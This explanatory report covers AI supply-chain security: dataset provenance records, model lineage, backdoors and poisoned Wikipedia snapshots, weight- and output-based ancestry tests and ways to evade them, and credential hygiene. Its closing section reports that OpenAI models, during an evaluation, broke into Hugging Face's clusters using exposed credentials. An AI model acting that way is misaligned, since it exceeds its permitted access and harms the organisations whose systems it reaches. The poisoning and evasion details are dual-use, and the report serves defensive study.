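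PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, describes history as a graph of entities, activities and agents. For the support conversations, the raw and cleaned files would be entities, the removal of customers' names would be an activity, and the engineer who ran it would be an agent. AI4EOSC and SetGo produce records in this form, and SetGo adds a SHA-256 hash for each data file.

C2PA began as a standard for revealing tampering with photos and videos, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes how a publisher can sign a list of a dataset's files, each with its address and hash. Large datasets can have a list of lists, with one list for the training data and others for the data used in testing. Separate lists are useful because an attacker can also do harm by moving records between the parts or changing the order in which a model sees them.

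SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software bills of materials, now have extensions for datasets and models. In 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons released Croissant, a format that describes a dataset's files and structure. Hugging Face generates Croissant descriptions automatically for many of the datasets it hosts. Automatic generation achieves wide coverage quickly, but the descriptions can't include a dataset's origin if the uploader never gave it.

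Publishers often leave out even the simplest information. According to Jewitt and colleagues, only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have their training datasets listed in the field provided. Some publishers may instead describe the data in a paper, where programs can't easily find it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of popular datasets labelled with the most common permissive licences did not include the licence text, although those licences require anyone who passes the data on to include it. The paper criticises the existing formats for assuming that reliable licence information exists.

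Good records get used when they are available. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents a large collection of openly licensed text, used the Data Provenance Initiative's annotations to choose fine-tuning datasets. It accepted only datasets with an audited open licence, public domain sources and no model-generated text. This suggests that the bottleneck is the manual research, not the choice of format. Developers should pick whichever format their tools already support and spend their effort on filling it in.

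### Text that another model wrote

Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, meaning text or images that another model generated. Longpre and colleagues found that synthetic text had become the fifth-largest source of tokens in the fine-tuning datasets they examined.

The usual records poorly describe the models that generate synthetic text. The most common entry for the generating model, on 15% of synthetic datasets, was "ChatGPT, version unspecified". The models behind that name have changed many times, so the entry doesn't identify which one generated the data. A useful record would include the dated snapshot, the prompts, the settings, the date and any source text in the prompts.

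Even a perfect entry traces synthetic data only to the model that generated it, and that model's own training data may be secret. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on data provenance, warns that synthetic data can pass on the generating model's biases and may contain proprietary text from that model's training data. If the company asks a hosted model to write 5,000 practice questions about kettles, it can't rule out that some closely follow a competitor's manual. It can compare the questions with manuals it knows about, but not with all of the hosted model's training data.

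### Deleting one customer's conversations

Suppose a customer asks the appliance company to delete a support conversation. With record-level provenance, an engineer can look up every dataset version that contains it and every adapter trained on those versions. Without it, the engineer has to search the text for the customer's name, which fails if someone removed the name during cleaning.

Deleting the conversation from the dataset doesn't remove its influence on the weights. Mahari and colleagues call training "largely irreversible", and the dependable remedy is to retrain without the record. The company can afford to do this for a small adapter, and could collect deletion requests and retrain once a month. Retraining a base model to remove a single record is not feasible. Companies should therefore keep personal data out of base models and, where possible, put it in a search index, where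 they can delete individual passages.

Deletion also conflicts with versioning. The snapshots kept for rollback still contain the conversation, and restoring one would bring it back. The company has to delete the conversation from those snapshots too, so it can no longer reproduce the old adapter exactly. It should also mark the old adapter's manifests as unusable. The deletion note should identify the conversation by a random number rather than its hash, because someone who guesses a short text can confirm the guess by hashing it.

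### A true record of a compromised source

Training data can be harmful even when every entry in the record is accurate, as Carlini and colleagues describe in the case of Wikipedia. Developers who train on its articles normally use the official copies, which Wikipedia produced twice a month at the time of the study. Volunteers remove most vandalism from the live site quickly, but if Wikipedia copies an article before they do, the vandalism stays in that copy permanently. The researchers showed that outsiders could predict quite closely when Wikipedia would copy a given article.

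The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated from past records of edits and corrections that an attacker could have got harmful text into 6.5% of the articles in a copy of the English Wikipedia. They don't expect attacks on that scale, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusers. But with more than six million articles, even a thousandth of that share would be about 400 articles.

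A developer who trained on the affected copy would have a flawless provenance record, with a respected source, an exact date and a matching hash. In a sense, the hash would even make things worse for the developer, because it guarantees that everyone who uses the copy gets the same harmful text.

Delaying the release of Wikipedia copies helps more against malicious edits than keeping better records. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. They estimate that moderators catch about half of all vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Malicious text that looks normal to a human reader would still get through.

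Developers can do something similar without waiting for Wikipedia to change its process, by comparing the copy they used with a later one and dropping any passage that editors have since removed as vandalism. They need to know which copy each article came from, so the provenance record should include the date of the copy as well as the name of the source.

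## Tracing which models derive from which

A developer who learns that one copy of Wikipedia contained harmful text can check whether its base model was trained on that copy. By then, other people may have built new models from the base model, and others may have built on those. Finding all of these models requires a record of which artifact came from which.

Lineage is a record in the form of a graph. Each node is an artifact, and each edge is a step that made one artifact from another, such as training or quantization. An artifact's ancestors are everything it came from, directly or through intermediate steps, and its descendants are everything made from it. Cesarano and Monperrus call an artifact traceable if someone can list and verify all its ancestors and descendants.

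People trace the graph backward to find where a defect began, and forward to find everything a bad artifact may have affected. Tracing backward works if each maker along the way recorded its own inputs. Tracing forward is harder because the maker of a base model usually doesn't know who built on it, so somebody has to collect all the other makers' records and follow the recorded links in reverse.

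### One bad ancestor and its descendants

Suppose a company publishes a base model called Alder, and four other models descend from it (all the names are invented):

| Model | How its developer made it | Direct parents |
|---|---|---|
| Birch | Fine-tuning | Alder and a set of medical texts |
| Cedar | Merging | Birch and Maple, an unrelated model |
| Dogwood | Distillation | Cedar and a set of questions |
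| Elm | Quantization | Dogwood |

Merging combines the weights of several models into one, often by averaging them. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. Dogwood, distilled from Cedar, started from random weights and learned from Cedar's answers, so it contains none of Cedar's weights.

Suppose somebody discovers a backdoor in Alder. A forward search returns Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, but some of them may not have the backdoor. Birch probably does if the fine-tuning was light. Averaging with Maple may have weakened the backdoor in Cedar. Dogwood may not have it if none of the questions contained the trigger, and Elm will probably behave like Dogwood. The search gives the owners a short list of models to test.

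If a user of Elm is the first to notice that a certain phrase produces nonsense, an engineer can work backward by trying the phrase on Dogwood, then on Cedar, then on both of Cedar's parents. Maple's output is normal but Birch's is not, so the engineer next checks Alder and the medical texts. Alder also produces nonsense, so the likely source is Alder's training data.

Both searches fail if Dogwood's developer never mentioned Cedar, because Dogwood and Elm then appear unrelated to Alder. Distillation is especially easy to leave out, since the student's file contains no part of the teacher.

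### Why several parents strain build records

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto, the formats for signed build records, can't represent such a graph because they assume a single parent and a repeatable step. The single-parent claim seems too strong, since ordinary programs also have many inputs. The build record for the chatbot's adapter listed a base model, a set of conversations and a container image, and Cedar's record could list Birch and Maple in the same way.

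The formats do fit models less well than programs, but for other reasons. Outsiders can rarely check a model's listed inputs by rebuilding it. A list of hashes also doesn't show what each parent contributed. Maple might account for 5% or 95% of Cedar's weights, and a reader of Dogwood's record needs to know that Cedar was a teacher, not a starting point. If the teacher was a hosted model, Dogwood's developer has no hash to list.

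Cesarano and Monperrus would also include decisions in the graph, such as the minimum safety score a checkpoint needed for release. If a company lowers that minimum, it may release a different checkpoint to customers even though the data and code are the same.

The larger obstacle is that each record belongs to a different organisation. These organisations have no agreed convention for what to disclose, and companies have commercial and legal reasons to disclose little. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest that companies exchange signed statements about particular properties of a model's ancestry without revealing the rest. A company might state, for example, that no ancestor of its model was trained on a certain dataset, though outsiders would still have to trust that the statement was true.

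### LAION-5B and the models nobody could list

The best-known forward search began in December 2023. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford University study, identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion captioned images. That number is a minimum because the researchers, who used hashes to identify the images, checked only part of the dataset, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023).

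Some of the affected models were easy to identify. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, had used LAION-5B, and its developer, Stability AI, had helped pay for the dataset, as 404 Media reported. But nobody could list all the models that people had made by fine-tuning or merging Stable Diffusion, or by training on LAION-5B themselves. Cesarano and Monperrus write that the Stanford report recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software connected the dataset to those models.

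Like the smaller LAION-400M, LAION-5B is a list of links, so its name alone doesn't show which pictures a developer downloaded. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset certainly had some of the illegal material, unless they had taken extraordinary precautions. A developer who used a filtered part of it would need a list of the images they downloaded to know whether they had any.

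LAION, the non-profit that published the dataset, took its datasets down to make sure they were safe before republishing them, according to a statement quoted by Fortune (2023). In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. That same month the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, describing this as a planned retirement, but other users re-uploaded their copies under a different account.

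Cleaning the dataset protects people who train on it later but doesn't change the models already trained on it. Developers who never named their training data had little reason to disclose that they had used the dataset, and some may even have started disclosing less because of the case.

### Where 16,977 flagged models ended up

Forward tracing is easier when the bad artifact is a model with a public name. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. Most concern was about files that can run code when someone loads them, but the flags also cover backdoors and unsafe operations while a model runs. The researchers searched for the models' names in public code and applications, and used Hugging Face's labels to find related models:

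| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub projects that publish packages | 68 | 185 packages |
| As the base of other models | 136 | 419 derived models |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

One sentiment classifier appeared in all four places. It had about 655,000 downloads, and its name occurred in 449 repositories and 82 hosted applications. Others had fine-tuned it into 24 more models. Only four of these had switched to the safer safetensors format, and most of the 24 had never been scanned.

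Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories to see how developers use flagged models. They used a program to convert the code around each model name into a graph of how data and decisions flow, then search for the most frequent patterns. None of the 195 distinct patterns included a check of a hash, a signature or any other evidence of the model's origin. Some of the developers' code tested a condition before loading the model, but only to choose between models or to see whether a copy was already on the computer.

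The researchers also looked at 554 loading calls where the flagged problem could matter, and 553 had no safeguard against it. In 261 cases, the developer had left out or switched off an available safeguard against unsafe files.

The flags come from an automatic scanner and are poor evidence of malice. The list includes YOLO11, an image-recognition model published under its own developer's name, and a test model from Hugging Face. The test model is the most frequently mentioned on the list, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, mostly in automated tests. A mention in code also doesn't prove that anyone runs that code.

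The absence of checks is striking, but the method could have missed some. A company might scan its models before they reach the program, or load them from an approved internal copy, and the Python files would show neither. The search also targeted frequent patterns, so it would probably miss a hash check that only a few projects perform.

Not all of the 419 derived models are infected, and the scanner had flagged 43 of them. Hidden code in a model file runs when somebody loads the file, but fine-tuning doesn't normally copy that code into the new file that the developer saves. A backdoor in the weights is more likely to pass to a derived model, and is also harder for a scanner to find.

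### Parent links that publishers declare themselves

The count of 419 depends on the `base_model` label, which publishers fill in themselves. They can omit the parent or name the wrong one, so the true number of descendants is probably higher.

Records that name a model's parent often don't show how the developer modified it. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of derivation were empty. The researchers trained a classifier to fill these gaps using a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. This works because derivation can change which settings appear in the file. Fine-tuned models, for example, often lose general settings such as `temperature` and gain task-specific ones.

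Filling in the missing methods raised the number of chains in which every step had a known method from 31,795 to 131,788. Fine-tuning turned out to be heavily under-reported, and many merges that had looked like isolated steps belonged to longer chains. The filled-in methods are predictions, so they are more useful for deciding where to look than for accusing anyone, and they can't identify a parent model that the publisher never named.

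### What an AI bill of materials contains

An AI bill of materials is meant to put information about a model into one machine-readable list that is distributed with it. The list typically includes the model's name, version, supplier, licence, training datasets and known limitations, with links to code and papers. Customers and some regulators want such lists.

SPDX 3.0, the Linux Foundation's format, describes models and datasets as separate entries linked by named relationships, such as "trained on". CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, treats a model as a component of a system and attaches a model card, a structured description of its purpose, performance and limits. Both formats can record several ancestors. Tan and colleagues propose using CycloneDX to record a model's hash, its file format, security scan results, and whether it contains custom code. Their gate could check these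 entries before admitting the model.

In practice, most of the interesting fields are empty. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used OWASP's generator to produce a CycloneDX list for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The generator reads a model's Hugging Face page and files and copies what it finds into the right fields:

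| Field | Share of lists that contain it |
|---|---|
| Name, type and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Almost every list had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text. The share with training datasets is much higher than the 7.1% that Jewitt and colleagues found for models on Hugging Face, perhaps because Erfan and colleagues left out rarely downloaded models.

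The generator also gives each list a score out of 100. The average was 54.31, which overstates how complete the documentation is, because twenty points go to required fields that the generator fills in for every model, such as the name of the format. A model with the lowest observed result in every category would get 49.1 points, or 46.6 after a 5% deduction for missing fields, which matches the lowest score in the sample. The highest score was 68.7, so even the best lists are incomplete. The average is about a third of the way from the lowest score to the highest.

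Some of the gaps probably come from the generator rather than the publishers. Seven of the model-card fields, including intended use, were empty in all 97,940 lists, even though many model pages describe an intended use. None of the three dozen or so fields in the study records the parent model, although Hugging Face has a label for it. Improving the generator should come first, because it would take less work than persuading tens of thousands of publishers to write more.

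Even a complete list would be a set of claims. A tool that generates the list from a web page copies the publisher's mistakes and omissions. A build record written during training is stronger evidence, but it won't show which teacher model was used if the teacher's answers were supplied as an ordinary text file. No list can show how much of an ancestor's behaviour a model has kept, so somebody has to examine the model to find out.

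### Detecting a shared ancestor in the weights

When a model's declared parentage is missing or doubtful, an investigator who has the weights of both the model and its possible parent can test the relationship statistically. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of whether two models started from separate random weights.

The method relies on hidden units, the small computing elements that make up a layer. Their order is arbitrary, since a developer could shuffle the units of a layer, along with their connections, and get exactly the same answers. Two models that started from different random weights have no reason to have similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning, on the other hand, changes the units but leaves them where they were. The test uses this as follows:

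1. It takes the same layer from both models and pairs each unit in one with a similar unit in the other.
2. It measures how well the pairing follows the original order, with unit 1 paired with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.
3. It converts the result into a p-value, the probability that two independent models would agree at least this well by chance.
4. It combines the p-values from all the layers into one.

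Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its ancestor Llama 2 was originally trained on. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derived from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

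The investigator sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01, about one independent pair in a hundred would look related. The related pairs were so far below 0.01 that the investigator could use a cut-off of one in a billion and still catch all of them.

Someone can hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that compares two sets of weights which must be shuffled together for the model to keep working. It gave near-zero values for every related pair they tried, even after they had retrained individual layers from scratch. The test also works across architectures, and they used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. Its results behaved like p-values in experiments, but there is no mathematical guarantee that they always will.

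Neither test shows which model came first, and two siblings look related just as a parent and child do. Neither can detect distillation, because a student that starts from its own random weights counts as independent. In the invented family, the tests could link Cedar to Alder but not Dogwood to Cedar. They also can't identify a shared dataset. The researchers trained two models on the same data from different random weights, and the tests correctly treated them as unrelated. The tests therefore wouldn't have helped find the models trained on LAION-5B.

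### Detecting a shared ancestor in the answers

An investigator who can only query a hosted model has to compare its outputs with those of its possible parent. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give both models the same random text fragments and count how often they continue with the same token. Some agreement is normal, so they also measure how often the suspect agrees with unrelated control models. They report a relationship only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with every control.

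On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80% to 90% of the existing relationships, and 90% to 95% of those it reported were real. It misses heavily modified models. False alarms tend to involve models trained separately on similar data or for the same special purpose, such as medicine. Asking more questions helped the test find more descendants but also produced more false alarms, because it began to detect these weaker similarities.

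The results depend heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10% of the reported relationships in the more varied group of models were real. An investigator who suspects a medical model should use other medical models as controls.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, use multiple-choice questions instead. They look for questions that the source model consistently and confidently gets wrong, but that an unrelated model doesn't get wrong in the same way. A suspect model that repeats many of these mistakes is probably related to the source. Forty such questions are enough, and checking a suspect takes 38 seconds.

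In a comparison on 770 pairs of models, Stemma found 87.8% of the related pairs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best of four earlier methods, including the one by Nikolić and colleagues, found 19.4%. Much of that gap arose because the source model often received questions in plain text while the suspected derivative received them in a chat format, which makes methods that compare wording less accurate. When both models received plain text, Stemma found 89.8% and the best earlier method 81.6%.

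Even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for searching a whole registry. Suppose 500 of 100,000 models descend from Alder. Stemma would find about 439 of them but would also flag about 995 unrelated models, more than two thirds of all the models it flagged. The test is more useful for checking a few models that other evidence already links to Alder.

### When a test can expose a false declaration

The clearest case is when a developer claims to have trained a model from scratch. If a weights test comparing it with an older model gives a very small p-value, independent training is no longer a believable explanation. Release dates or training logs can usually show which model came first.

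A match based only on the models' answers is weaker evidence of derivation, because shared training data can also make models agree. It justifies asking the developer for the weights or the training records. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their score as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement, because a false accusation can cause legal and reputational harm.

A publisher's false claim that a model derives from a respectable parent is harder to refute. If tests find no relationship, the claim may be false, or the publisher may have distilled the parent or changed its weights beyond recognition. If the publisher claims ordinary fine-tuning, which leaves the hidden units in place, a negative result from the weights test is strong grounds for doubt. If the publisher claims the model is a quantized copy, repeating the conversion gives better evidence, provided the publisher has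 disclosed enough to do so.

All of these tests need a candidate to compare against. If Dogwood's developer names no teacher, an investigator has to guess that the teacher might be Cedar before any test can help. For the output tests, both papers also assume that the developer isn't trying to evade them. Someone who knows that Stemma draws its questions from a public exam set could train the suspect model to answer those questions differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest using private questions to make this harder.

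## Managing the credentials that guard models and pipelines

Tests of a model's ancestry can expose a dishonest publisher, but they don't help when a thief uploads a model with an honest publisher's credential. Users may have no way to tell that someone else uploaded it. The appliance company therefore needs to know which credentials its chatbot project holds, which people and programs can use them, and how to disable each one quickly.

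### What a thief gains from each credential

Even a small AI project is likely to hold most of these:

| Credential | What the project needs it for | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry write token | Uploading models or packages | Publish a malicious version in the owner's name |
| Registry read token | Downloading private models and datasets | Copy unreleased weights or private data |
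| Code-hosting token | Changing code and starting builds | Alter a training script or release, and look for further credentials |
| Cloud key | Using rented storage and servers | Copy or replace stored files, and run GPUs at the owner's expense |
| Model-provider key | Querying a hosted model | Run queries at the owner's expense |
| Agent's token | Letting an AI agent act on other systems | Anything the agent may do |

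SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data* describes "LLMjacking", in which criminals sell access to AI services through stolen model-provider keys. A key's owner may first notice the theft on the monthly bill, so a spending limit is a useful safeguard. A spending limit doesn't protect against a stolen write token, because an attacker can use one to harm everyone who downloads the owner's models without costing the owner anything at first.

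How much a thief gains from a stolen credential depends more on its permissions than on its type. A cloud key that can read one folder of product manuals is a minor loss, but one with administrator rights could let the thief take the support conversations, the adapter and the search index, and create more keys.

### From issue to revocation

Suppose the company's pipeline uploads each new adapter to a private repository on Hugging Face, and needs a write token to do so. The token's life should have six stages:

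1. Issue. An engineer creates the token and records who is responsible for it and which program needs it.
2. Limit. The engineer restricts the token to that one repository, as far as the registry allows, and gives it an expiry date.
3. Store. The token goes into a secrets manager, a service that encrypts credentials and hands them only to approved people and programs.
4. Use. The pipeline fetches the token when a job needs it and keeps it out of its logs.
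5. Rotate. Every few months, the engineer creates a new token and switches the pipeline to it.
6. Revoke. The engineer tells Hugging Face to stop accepting the old token.

In a routine rotation, a company revokes the old token last so that the pipeline keeps running. After a suspected theft, it should revoke the old token first, even if uploads then fail for an hour. If it issues a new token but forgets to revoke the old one, a thief may still have a working token.

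The third stage often goes wrong because people and programs make copies of credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyses data stolen by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and collected credentials from the machines it infected. The data came from 6,943 machines and contained 33,185 different secrets (GitGuardian's word for keys, tokens and passwords), at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files and build outputs. About 59% of the machines were automated build machines, not personal computers, so many of the stolen secrets came from infrastructure that whole teams share.

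All those copies make rotation harder. An engineer who revokes a key may break a program that nobody remembered was using it, and GitGuardian thinks many teams leave leaked keys active for this reason. The engineer can use the record from the first stage to find which programs to update.

### Deleting a leaked key leaves it working

Suppose an engineer uploads a training script containing a Hugging Face token to a public repository, notices an hour later and deletes the line. The token is still in the repository's commit history. Even if the engineer erases the history too, anyone who copied the repository during that hour still has the token, and Hugging Face will accept it until somebody revokes it.

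GitGuardian saw the same thing happen with container images. Its researchers looked for private registries that organisations had accidentally left open to the internet. About 18% of the registries went offline within weeks of the scan, but some of the credentials the researchers had found still worked afterward because the owners had not disabled them.

Leaked credentials can keep working for years. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had found on public GitHub and confirmed as working in 2022, and just over 64% still worked. A year earlier the share was nearly 70%, so only about one in twelve of the remaining credentials stopped working during 2025. The report's headline gives the figure as 64% of all secrets leaked in 2022, but the test covered only those that GitGuardian had confirmed. GitGuardian also estimates that about 10% of working credentials give access only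 to something unimportant, such as a test environment. An unrevoked key played a part in the 2026 compromises of LiteLLM, a package for calling models from different providers.

Revocation doesn't undo what a thief has already done. The company should check its logs for uploads and downloads it can't explain, compare its published files with its manifests, and look for new credentials that the thief may have created to get back in.

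### Publishing without a stored token

A pipeline can sometimes manage without any stored token. PyPI offers a method called trusted publishing, in which it issues a new token for each release. A maintainer first tells PyPI which code repository may publish the package, and which workflow in it, meaning the script that builds and releases the software. If the code is on GitHub, each release then follows the steps that Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) describes:

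1. GitHub runs the workflow, which builds the package.
2. The workflow asks GitHub for an identity token, a short signed statement that names the repository and the workflow.
3. The workflow sends this identity token to PyPI.
4. PyPI checks GitHub's signature and looks for packages whose maintainers have approved that repository and workflow.
5. If it finds any, PyPI returns an upload token for those packages.
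6. The workflow uploads the release with the upload token.

The upload token expires 15 minutes after PyPI creates it. PyPI contrasts this with its ordinary tokens, which a thief can use until the owner notices and revokes them:

| | Stored token | Trusted publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the token | A person, once | PyPI, for every release |
| Where it is between releases | In the build service's settings, and perhaps in forgotten copies | Nowhere |
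| How long it works | Until someone revokes it, unless it has an expiry date | 15 minutes |
| What a thief can do with a copy from last month | Publish | Nothing |
| What a thief can do from inside the release workflow | Publish | Publish |

The last row describes the May 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries that used npm's version of trusted publishing. An attacker ran code inside TanStack's release pipeline and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes, so a 15-minute limit would not have stopped the attack. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45321 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the attacker had not modified the publishing workflow, and npm accepted the uploads because they came from the approved publisher. InfoQ (2026) reports that no stored npm token was involved.

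The damage spread to TanStack's users. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, traced an incident of its own to the attack. Investigators from the security company Mandiant started work there on June 1, three weeks after the malicious packages appeared. They found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana Labs delivers to its users.

PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that a weakness in a release workflow can be as bad as a stolen credential. It recommends three restrictions:

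- The package should be built in one job and published in another, so that code from outsiders that runs during the build cannot request an identity token.
- A named person should approve each release.
- Only maintainers should be able to create the version tags that start a release.

The first restriction would have made the TanStack attack harder but perhaps not impossible, since malicious code in the build job can still alter the package before the publishing job uploads it. The second gives someone a chance to notice an unplanned release. It adds a few minutes to each release, which is a small delay for a package or model that other people depend on.

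Trusted publishing also leaves some administrative gaps. PyPI attaches each approval to a package rather than to a person, so removing a departing maintainer doesn't remove the publishers they approved. On GitLab, a stranger who re-registers a deleted account name can obtain identity tokens that PyPI still accepts, a problem similar to the reuse of old account names on Hugging Face. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* explains that one upload token works for every package that has approved the same workflow. A single hijacked workflow may therefore expose several packages.

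These gaps are much less dangerous than a permanent token with forgotten copies, so a project that can use trusted publishing should do so. It should then revoke its old tokens, because a thief can publish with a stolen one for as long as it works. Most publishing on PyPI apparently hasn't switched yet. Uptake of trusted publishing was just over 25% in October 2025, according to a talk at Open Source Summit North America (2026). Registries also need time to support it. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, advises them to write separate checks for each build service, because every service describes its workflows differently.

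### How many keys leak

Most figures on leaked keys come from companies that sell tools or services for finding them. GitGuardian is one. Wiz, a cloud security company, surveyed leading AI companies in November 2025, as Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks* reported. Truffle Security searched a web archive for working keys, which Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, describes. All three benefit if readers are alarmed, and they counted very different things:

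| Study | Where it looked | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian, 2026 | Public GitHub commits from 2025 | Leaked keys for AI services, whether or not they worked | 1,275,105 |
| Wiz, 2025 | GitHub accounts linked to companies on the Forbes AI 50 list | Companies with at least one verified leak | 65% |
| Leon, 2025 | 2.67 billion web pages | Different keys and passwords that worked | 11,908 |

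GitGuardian counted 81% more leaked AI keys than in 2024. Public commits grew by 42.7%, so leaked AI keys per commit rose by about 27%. Leaked secrets of all kinds grew by only 34%, so the number per commit fell slightly. One reason may be that GitHub blocks uploads containing keys it recognises. GitGuardian suggests that this protection is slow to cover new AI providers, and found 113,000 leaked keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer.

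The 81% growth figure may be too high. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and says it can now link keys to a specific provider when it might earlier have classed them as generic. It reprocessed its older data with a better false-alarm filter to keep the years comparable, but it doesn't say whether it also ran the new detectors on that data. The total also includes strings that clearly match a provider's format, which GitGuardian counts without checking whether they work as keys.

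Wiz searched fewer places in more depth. TechRepublic's *AI Giants Accidentally Leaking Secrets on GitHub* reports that it looked in deleted repositories and developers' copies of projects, and that some of the keys it found could have opened private models or training data. According to DIGIT, Wiz also searched the personal accounts of people it could link to a company, for example through their activity on Hugging Face. One company with no public repositories and only 14 members had still leaked secrets, while another with 60 public repositories had not.

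Wiz's 65% is probably the share of companies with a detectable presence on GitHub that had leaked keys, as CyberMaterial reports. News reports commonly give it as a share of all 50 companies, but 32 out of 50 would be 64% and 33 would be 66%. Wiz counted any company with at least one leaked key, so the figure shows that leaks are common at leading AI companies but not that most of them had a serious one.

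Truffle Security's count is the most conservative, because it includes only keys and passwords that the company used to log in. The company scanned pages from the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of websites that many developers use as training data. About one page in a thousand contained a working secret, and 63% of the secrets appeared on more than one page. Leon's title overstates the evidence, because Truffle Security had no access to DeepSeek's training data and scanned an archive of the kind that DeepSeek has used. The most common finds were keys for Mailchimp, an email marketing service, so the study is better evidence about careless web developers than about AI companies.

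Truffle Security could not explain the problem to about 12,000 website owners, so it contacted the services that had issued the most keys and got several thousand keys revoked or replaced.

Academic studies of model registries are less helpful on this point. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 Hugging Face users and examined the registry's defences against a standard checklist of six kinds of threat. They assessed four, including impersonation and tampering, but not information disclosure, which would cover leaked keys. A count of working keys in model repositories by researchers with no commercial interest would be valuable.

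### Notebooks, clusters and configuration files

Several habits in AI development spread credentials. Data scientists often work in notebooks, documents that store code together with its output. A key typed in to try out a model, or printed by the code by accident, stays in the notebook, and colleagues then share the whole file for the charts.

Training and serving usually happen on clusters, groups of machines that many jobs share. The jobs need credentials to fetch data and save checkpoints. If they all use the same powerful key, any dataset or model that runs code in one job can reach everything the key opens. Each job should therefore have its own identity and only the access it needs. SPIFFE, an open standard for giving running programs an identity, works like trusted publishing, in that a program proves what it is and receives a credential that soon expires.

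Tool configuration files are a newer source of leaked credentials. Developers connect models to databases, search engines and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the settings for each connection often include a key. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked. It partly blames official setup guides, which often show users how to write the key directly into the file. Correcting those examples would take little effort and would probably help more than telling users to be careful.

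Coding assistants may also have increased leaks for a time. GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of the 2025 commits co-written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The 3.2% figure is doubtful, because the same report gives a peak monthly rate of 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, and an annual average can't be higher than the worst month. For much of the year, Claude Code commits were also about twice as long as other commits, so the rate per line of code may have been similar. By December, their rate had fallen to 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, in line with commits by people alone.

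### Credentials at stake in two attacks on Hugging Face

The intruder in Hugging Face's July 2026 incident took cloud and cluster credentials and used them to reach several internal clusters over a weekend. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the intruder's progress after getting in depended mostly on these exposed credentials. It recommends the familiar remedies of minimal permissions, short-lived credentials, and monitoring of the accounts that programs use.

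After revoking the credentials it knew were affected, Hugging Face began replacing others as a precaution. It rebuilt the compromised machines and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It also checked its container images and published packages, found them clean, and advised all users to replace their access tokens. This advice is sensible, but following it is laborious for users with copies of a token in several pipelines.

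The attacker's activity log referred to credentials. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the work. It then used a model on its own servers, which kept the credentials in-house. OpenAI's models had carried out the intrusion during an evaluation, and OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help establish what the models had done in both companies' networks (OpenAI, 2026).

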